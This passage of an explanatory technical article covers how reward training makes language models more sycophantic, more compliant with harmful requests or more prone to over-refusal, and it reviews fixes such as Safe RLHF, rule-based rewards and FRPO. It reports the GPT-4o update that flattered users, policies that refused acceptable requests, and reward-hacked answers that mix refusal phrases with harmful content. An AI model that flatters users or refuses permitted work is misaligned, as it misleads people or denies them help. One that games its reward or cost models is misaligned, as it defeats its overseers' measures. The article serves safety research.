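Google attributes the regressions partly to its work on instruction following, and says that newer models are more willing to engage with prompts that older ones may have refused by mistake. Its staff also reviewed the flagged responses by hand and concluded that they were overwhelmingly either false positives or not egregious. Most of the real violations were sexual or hateful content that users had explicitly requested, usually for creative writing such as historical fiction.

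Those explanations are compatible. A grader that wrongly flags some acceptable answers would do so for both models, but more often for the new one if it answered more borderline requests. Google DeepMind doesn't say what fraction of the flagged responses were false positives. It also doesn't say how often either model broke the rules, so a rise of 8.7 points could be a small relative change or a several-fold increase. Separate evaluators, using test prompts hidden from the development team, found similar content safety in the two models, which suggests that the automated tests overstated the change.

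The cause is even less certain. Google links the rise to better instruction following but reports no comparison in which only that part of training changed. It also doesn't describe the reward on harmful requests, so readers can't tell whether the cause was a positive reward gap, a flawed measure of harm or a change that spread from ordinary requests to harmful ones.

The 2025 card states that a positive number means more violations, but later cards are less clear. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) give no such rule for the safety tests. Google describes both models as safer than their predecessors, and the main safety figures are negative or zero, so a minus sign must still mean fewer violations. *Gemini 3.6 Flash* is consistent with this reading because it reports a negative figure alongside a claim of improvement. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* labels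 the text result "Lower is better". The table also includes one of the larger Pro models, from the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

| Model | Compared with | Change in text violations (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash, preview | 2.0 Flash | +4.1 |
| 2.5 Flash, general release | 2.0 Flash | +8.7 |
| 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 |
| 3.1 Pro | 3.0 Pro | +0.10 |
| 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | −3.9 |
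| 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 |
| 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 |

No later model repeats the 2025 jump. Google considers 3.7 Flash similar to 3.6 Flash, despite the small rise. Readers can't simply add up the changes to compare the newest model with the oldest, because Google revises its tests and warns that results from different cards are not directly comparable. This makes slow drift hard to see. If each model were one point worse than the last, Google could truthfully report a small change on every card, and no published number would show the total.

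### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model praised poor ideas, validated users' doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In May 2025, it explained what had gone wrong in a post titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

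The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose sycophantic responses to some prompts earn on average 1 point less reward than honest ones, and two separate changes to the reward each add 0.6 points to the sycophantic responses. With either change alone, sycophantic responses still earn 0.4 points less, and light optimisation reduces sycophancy. With both changes, they earn 0.2 points more, and optimisation increases sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish the actual reward gaps or an experiment that removed one change at a time, so its account of the cause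 is a judgement by people who knew the training run, not a measured result.

OpenAI reported that its automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, as did trials with a small number of users. Its safety evaluations focused on direct harm from malicious users, and no test in the release process specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the evaluation results and the trial users' reactions were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

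The trials with users were very unlikely to catch the problem. If people tend to rate agreeable answers more highly, a model trained partly on those ratings will look better to the next group of users as it becomes more sycophantic. Bai and colleagues' check with two reward models has the same weakness when neither reward model has learned about harm.

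## Putting harm into the objective, and the cost in over-refusal

If a reward favours compliance, the most direct fix is to train on a measure of harm as well as a measure of helpfulness. The developer then has to decide how heavily to weight harm against helpfulness. With too little weight on harm, training still makes the policy more likely to comply with harmful requests, and with too much, the policy becomes more likely to refuse acceptable ones. Over-refusal can also increase if the measure gives high harm scores to harmless text that contains alarming words.

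### A separate cost with a limit

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) had crowdworkers compare each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, well-organised instructions count as more helpful than a refusal but less harmless. The helpfulness reward therefore scores compliance above refusal on such requests by design, and a second model has to counter it. Splitting the question also made it easier to answer. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when asked for a single overall preference.

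The second model, called a *cost model*, gives each response a cost C(x, y) that is higher for more harmful responses. A limit on cost needs a meaningful zero, which comparisons can't supply because they determine only differences. The crowdworkers therefore also labelled each response safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. Training treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of zero:

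P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−C)

A cost of 3 corresponds to a 95% chance that a rater would call the response unsafe. A cost model trained on comparisons alone correctly classified only 55.4% of test responses as safe or unsafe, compared with 95.6% for the first-round model trained with labels.

Ideally, no response would ever cost more than zero. Training can't guarantee that for every possible response, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

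maximise average R(x, y), subject to average C(x, y) ≤ L

R is the helpfulness reward. The limit L was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. To solve the problem, they used a *Lagrange multiplier*, which turns the limit into a price. The policy maximises

average R − μ × (average C − L)

with the usual KL penalty on top. The multiplier μ is never negative, and it changes during training. (Dai and colleagues call it λ, which is the KL coefficient here.) After each step,

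ln μ(new) = ln μ + α × μ × (average C − L)

where α is a small learning rate and the average cost comes from recent responses. Suppose μ is 1 and α is 0.04, as at the start of the third round. If the average cost is two points over the limit, μ rises by about 8% in one step. If it is two points under, μ falls by about 8%.

On a harmful request, the gap that drives training is now the reward gap minus μ times the cost gap. Suppose compliance earns two more points of reward than refusal and has a cost of +3, while refusal has a cost of −3. The combined gap is 2 − 6μ, so refusal scores higher once μ exceeds one third. μ keeps rising while the average cost is over the limit, so the developer doesn't need to know the reward gap in advance, which a KL penalty would require.

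Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small model tuned to follow instructions. In each of three rounds, they collected new comparisons of the latest model's responses, trained new reward and cost models and ran reinforcement learning. Before the second and third rounds, they also attacked the model with prompts and added the successful ones to the data. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts to be harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's responses. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which means raters would prefer it to the original about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

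These results come from a model that often complied with harmful requests to begin with, so they show that the method can teach refusal but not whether it can protect refusals a model already has. The team also did not report refusals of harmless requests separately, so a gain in average helpfulness could hide some over-refusal.

Safe RLHF compared its moving multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the moving multiplier. This is weaker evidence for moving the multiplier than it seems, because if training reached the optimum, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value would give the same policy, provided the KL penalty matched too. The moving multiplier probably helps mainly by finding a good weight automatically,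 which seven widely spaced values could easily have missed.

### What a limit on the average permits

A policy can keep its average cost within the limit while some of its responses are very harmful. If its safe responses have a cost of −10 and its worst have a cost of +20, up to 23% of its responses could be of the worst kind even with a limit of −3. The average also covers ordinary requests, so very safe answers about cooking can offset dangerous answers about poisons.

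Training tends to use up this slack. When the average cost is below the limit, μ falls and harm is penalised less, until either the average reaches the limit or μ reaches zero. The policy then complies wherever the reward gap is large relative to the cost gap. In the example above, at μ = 0.5, a cost gap of 6 prevents compliance when the reward gap is 2, but not when it is 4.

The cost also reflects how confident a rater would be that a response is unsafe, not how much damage it could do, and the comparisons only pair responses to the same prompt. Tips on shoplifting and instructions for a nerve agent could therefore have similar costs if raters would almost certainly judge both unsafe.

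Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, addressed a related weakness. Training estimates the average cost from samples, so a policy may appear to meet the limit by luck. Their method has two stages. During training, the constraint is deliberately pessimistic:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ L

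K depends on the confidence the developer wants and the number of samples. After training, the policy answers a set of prompts not used in training, and a statistical test computes an upper bound on the policy's true average cost. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the earlier model.

Suppose the limit is zero and the held-out responses have an average cost of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 5. With 1,000 responses, the 95% upper bound is about −0.24, so the policy passes. With 100 responses, the bound is +0.33, and the same policy fails because there is too little evidence that it meets the limit. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chance of returning a policy that breaks the limit is at most the level the developer chooses, here 5%. They applied the method to three models of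 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and report that it produced safe models with high probability.

The guarantee still covers only the average cost, so a policy can pass the test and give rare but severely harmful responses. If one response in 10,000 is disastrous, a test with 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing none. Rare, very large costs also undermine the test, which assumes that sample averages roughly follow a bell curve. The paper gives a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which avoids this assumption but requires costs to have a known minimum and maximum.

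Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safe and unsafe labels used in *Safe RLHF*, so zero is also a less reliable boundary between safe and unsafe responses. An average cost below zero then has no fixed relation to the share of harmful responses. A developer who wanted a guarantee about severely harmful responses could give each one a cost of 1 and every other response a cost of 0. The average cost would then be the rate of severely harmful responses, and the held-out test would put an upper bound on that rate. Showing that the rate is very low would take thousands of responses and a reliable way to identify severe harm.

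### Rules added to a helpfulness reward

Crowdworkers' comparisons are a slow way to convey a detailed policy. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI instead broke the policy down into simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "judges the user" or "complies with the request". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and these probabilities enter the reward:

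total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is one of the probabilities, or a combination of several, and each w is a weight.

To find the weights, the team generated four responses to each safety-related prompt and ranked them by the written policy. If a request calls for a firm refusal, a brief and polite refusal ranks first, clumsy or judgemental refusals come next, and an answer with the forbidden content comes last. If the request is acceptable, refusing ranks low. The fitting procedure then penalises the weights whenever a better response's total reward is less than one point above a worse one's. With a perfect fit, the ideal refusal would therefore score at least one point more than the forbidden answer, even if the helpfulness reward alone had favoured the forbidden answer. The researchers needed only 518 hand-labelled responses, which they used to tune the grader's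 instructions.

Mu and colleagues compared three policies of about GPT-4's size. One used the helpful-only reward, one added human comparisons about safety, and one added the rules. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which policy produced them, and an automated grader judged a separate set.

| Reward | Unsafe, human judges | Over-refusal, human judges | Unsafe, automated | Over-refusal, automated |
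|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| With human safety data | 0.0% | 15.3% | 1.0% | 15.6% |
| With rules | 2.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.1% |

Training on human safety data removed nearly all the unsafe responses, but it raised over-refusal by 13.4 percentage points according to human judges. Training with rules removed about half of the unsafe responses, and the rise in over-refusal that the judges found was small enough to be noise. On the unsafe prompts from WildChat, the policy trained with rules gave disallowed content in 4–5% of responses, depending on the classifier. This rate was far lower than the helpful-only policy's but several times that of the policy trained on human data.

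The best policy depends on how much each of the two errors matters. The team combined them into an F1 score, which treats them as equally important. The policy trained with rules scored highest, at 97.1, followed by the helpful-only policy at 95.8 and the policy trained on human safety data at 91.7. A developer worried mainly about help with serious crimes might still reasonably choose the policy trained on human safety data.

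Changing the weights also moves a policy along this trade-off. With the fitted weights, a smaller policy gave 5.5% unsafe responses and 6.3% over-refusal. (These figures come from the appendix table with the apparently swapped headings, read the way the main text implies.) Weights that the researchers chose by hand gave 3.8% and 9.7%, and multiplying those weights by ten gave 1.4% and 12.3%.

The method depends heavily on the grader. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%. With smaller graders, safety stayed about the same but over-refusal rose. The human judgements are more persuasive than the automated results, which come from the same kind of grader as the reward and could share its mistakes. Rules suit this problem because a refusal is easy to recognise, but they would be harder to write for a quality such as good prose.

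### The smallest penalty that stops the drift

Shapira and colleagues worked out how large a correction would keep optimisation from making an unwanted behaviour more common. Among the policies that show the behaviour no more often than the reference policy does, they look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from π_β, the policy that unrestricted training would reach. They aim to prevent the increase while otherwise keeping as much as possible of what training achieved.

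For harmful compliance, g is again 1 for a compliant response and 0 for a refusal, and a multiplier turns the restriction into a price on g. The argument that gave the formula for the optimal policy then shows that the answer is π_β with each compliant response's probability multiplied by a constant below one, followed by rescaling. That is the same policy that training would reach with the corrected reward

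r(x, y) − c × g(x, y)

for some penalty c. Without the penalty, optimisation multiplies the odds of compliance by m₁/m₀, the ratio of the average weights exp(βr) of compliant responses and refusals. The penalty multiplies the odds by exp(−βc). The two effects cancel when

c = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, compliance wouldn't rise anyway and c is zero.

If all compliant responses share one reward and all refusals share another, c is the reward gap. In the log-odds example, where the gap is one point, a penalty of one point keeps compliance at 1% for every β. Without the penalty, compliance reaches 92% at β = 7. A penalty of 0.9 limits compliance to 2% at β = 7, but compliance still approaches 100% at β = 1,000 because β multiplies the remaining gap of 0.1.

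The penalty has to grow with β when a few compliant answers have very high rewards. In the earlier example where excellent answers score 3, refusals score 1 and nearly all compliant answers score 0, no penalty is needed at β = 1.3. At β = 5, the required penalty is 1.08 points, even though refusals still score higher on average than compliant answers. A penalty set after a light training run could therefore be too small for a longer one.

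The correction preserves the reference policy's rate of compliance with harmful requests, which is useful if that policy refuses reliably. But if the reference policy complies with 39% of harmful requests, as the OLMo 3 base model did on one benchmark, the corrected policy will too. Lowering the rate requires a larger penalty.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all relevant prompts, which holds the average rate steady. Applied to harmful requests, a single penalty would still allow compliance to rise on prompts where the reward gap is unusually large, as long as it fell on others. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N, but their own analysis of the penalty is theoretical.

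All of this requires a way to compute g during training. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues need a detector of agreement, and they warn that optimising against an imperfect one risks exploiting its errors. For harmful compliance, a classifier would have to recognise both that a request is harmful and that the response gives real help.

The log-odds example shows roughly how accurate the classifier must be. Suppose it misses one compliant answer in 20, perhaps because those answers are phrased as fiction, so they escape the penalty and keep their one-point lead over refusals. At β = 7, compliance then rises from 1% to 36%, and about 98% of the compliant answers are ones the classifier misses. A larger penalty barely helps, because it applies only to answers the classifier already catches. To keep compliance below 2%, the classifier could miss no more than about one compliant answer in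 1,000.

False alarms cause the opposite problem, over-refusal. Suppose the policy initially answers an acceptable request 95% of the time, and answering earns half a point more than refusing. If the classifier always misclassifies the answer as harmful compliance and subtracts one point, refusing scores half a point more than answering. At β = 7, the refusal rate rises from 5% to 64%.

### When refusing is the easy way to score

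A refusal takes no knowledge or skill, and it is nearly always among the best responses on a measure of harm alone. A policy trained hard on such a measure can therefore learn to refuse almost everything. A test of harmful compliance would not reveal the problem, because a model that always refuses gets a perfect score.

In their first run with human safety data, Mu and colleagues trained a policy that refused every acceptable request in their evaluation. They traced the failure to the comparison data. Annotators had not been told how many acceptable requests should include a low-rated refusal, and only a third did. The data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones, and the reward model trained on it scored refusals of acceptable requests almost as high as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1% of all the comparisons, so even a small amount of data can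 shift a policy when no other data covers the same requests.

The team repaired the data by adding a low-rated refusal to the comparisons for every acceptable request. The policy in the table was trained on the repaired data and still refused about 15% of acceptable requests. Adding the rules to the reward lowered over-refusal by another 16 points in the smaller policy, where the problem was worse. A higher proportion of requests that should be refused made the policy safer but also more likely to over-refuse.

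An April 2022 Anthropic paper by Bai and colleagues had already described the same failure in policies that over-optimised harmlessness and became evasive about mildly sensitive questions. The over-trained policies in *Constitutional AI* also added stock reassurances to most red-team responses, which a measure of harmlessness rewards but which made the responses no more useful.

The log-odds equation also applies to over-refusal. If a reward favours refusing acceptable requests as well as harmful ones, stronger optimisation makes the model both less harmful and less useful. A developer therefore needs to measure the reward gap between complying and refusing on two sets of requests: those the model should refuse, and those that sound alarming but are acceptable. The reward should favour refusal on the first set and compliance on the second.

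Part of the difficulty comes from treating every request as one to answer or refuse. A question about how locks work could come from a burglar or from someone shut out of their own house. OpenAI's 2025 work on safe completions bases training on the safety of the response rather than of the request. It rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within a safety policy, so a partial answer can earn more reward than either a refusal or full instructions.

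Multiplying a safety score by a helpfulness score favours responses that are both safe and helpful. Suppose a refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, detailed burglary instructions score 0 and 1, and a general explanation of locks scores 1 and 0.6. The products are 0.1, 0 and 0.6, so the general explanation scores highest. If the scores were added with fixed weights, a response could make up for being unsafe by being helpful enough, whereas multiplying by a safety score of zero always gives zero.

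Such a reward encourages useful, harmless answers that plain refusal training would ignore. It also encourages answers as close as possible to the limit of what the safety score allows. An error in the score near that limit could therefore matter more than it would for a model that simply refused.

### Refusals that survive later training

Adding harm to the objective does not stop refusals from disappearing later, when the model trains on mathematics or another unrelated task. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) tried to guard against this during safety training. Their method, FRPO, maximises the reward that would remain after the worst change to the policy within a fixed KL distance. It assumes only that later training keeps the policy within that distance.

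The worst change has a simple form. It multiplies the probability of each response by exp(−r/T) and rescales, which is the formula for the optimal policy with the sign of the reward reversed. The positive number T depends on how large a change the developer wants to withstand. (Sabbaghi and colleagues call it λ.) Substituting this into the objective gives

robust reward = −T × ln(average of exp(−r/T))

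with the usual KL penalty subtracted. When T is very large, this is the ordinary average reward and the method becomes GRPO. When T is small, the responses with the lowest rewards dominate.

Suppose refusals earn 1 and compliant answers earn 0. Lowering compliance from 1% to 0.1% raises the ordinary average reward only from 0.990 to 0.999, but it raises the robust reward with T = 0.2 from 0.82 to 0.97. The robust reward therefore still provides an incentive to remove rare compliant answers when the ordinary average provides almost none. Later training could make those answers common.

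Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a Mistral model and a Qwen model of about 7 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using either GRPO or FRPO with T = 0.2. The resulting models were equally safe at first. After further fine-tuning on general instructions or school mathematics, the FRPO models refused more of the harmful requests in HarmBench and gave less harmful answers on a second benchmark. The difference was larger for Mistral, which has weaker built-in safeguards, although its safety still declined even with FRPO. Across 48 combinations of dataset, learning rate and other settings, the Mistral model trained with FRPO kept a higher safety reward than the one trained with GRPO.

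The FRPO version of Mistral seems to have kept its refusals without learning less from the mathematics training. It answered 56.2% of the problems correctly afterwards, compared with 55.5% for the GRPO version.

Another experiment suggests that the effect isn't specific to refusals. The team trained one mathematics model with GRPO and another with FRPO, both to 73.0% accuracy on a standard test, and then fine-tuned both on code. Accuracy in mathematics fell to 42.3% with GRPO and to 64.5% with FRPO at T = 2, while the two models' coding scores were almost the same. The best T was ten times larger than in the safety experiment, as the theory predicts, because rewards varied about ten times as much.

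The most relevant test for a helpfulness reward was a later stage of reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general preference comparisons. Smaller values of T again preserved more safety but slightly reduced helpfulness. But FRPO protects only against changes of limited size. If the later stage includes harmful requests and rewards compliance with them, starting from a lower compliance rate only delays the rise in compliance.

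### Matching the method to the cause

Safe RLHF, rule-based rewards and the closed-form penalty all add a preference for refusing harmful requests, which a reward based only on helpfulness judgements lacks. The training mix still has to include harmful requests. When Mu and colleagues trained the policy on a larger share of their safety prompts, it became safer and slightly more prone to over-refusal.

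None of these methods removes the second cause of drift, a flawed measure of harm, because each depends on a learned cost model, a grader or a classifier. Optimisation can exploit errors in a cost model just as it exploits those in a reward model. Dai and colleagues warn that continued training against the same reward and cost models easily leads to reward hacking. They compared checkpoints from each run, using a small human evaluation and separately trained scoring models, and chose one from before reward hacking began.

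Some of their red-teaming results look like this kind of failure. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, the first-round model declined to answer, then described suitable weapons, then declined again. Dai and colleagues see such answers as an intermediate stage towards a model that is both helpful and harmless. The answers would also be consistent with a policy that had learned to satisfy two imperfect models at once, using refusal phrases to lower the cost model's score and content to raise the reward model's. The third-round model, trained with new cost models and red-team prompts, refused the same request without describing any weapons.

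The cost model can become less reliable even with new data. Its accuracy at telling safe responses from unsafe ones fell from 95.6% in the first round to about 85% in the next two, perhaps because the remaining harmful responses were harder to recognise. The high-confidence test can't detect these errors because it scores responses to new prompts with the same cost model that guided training. A policy that has learned to exploit the cost model's errors can therefore pass. Detecting this requires a different measure of harm, preferably new human labels.

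FRPO addresses the third cause, the loss of refusals during unrelated training, but it uses a safety reward to determine which behaviour to protect. If that reward gives high scores to some harmful answers, FRPO will make those answers harder to remove too.
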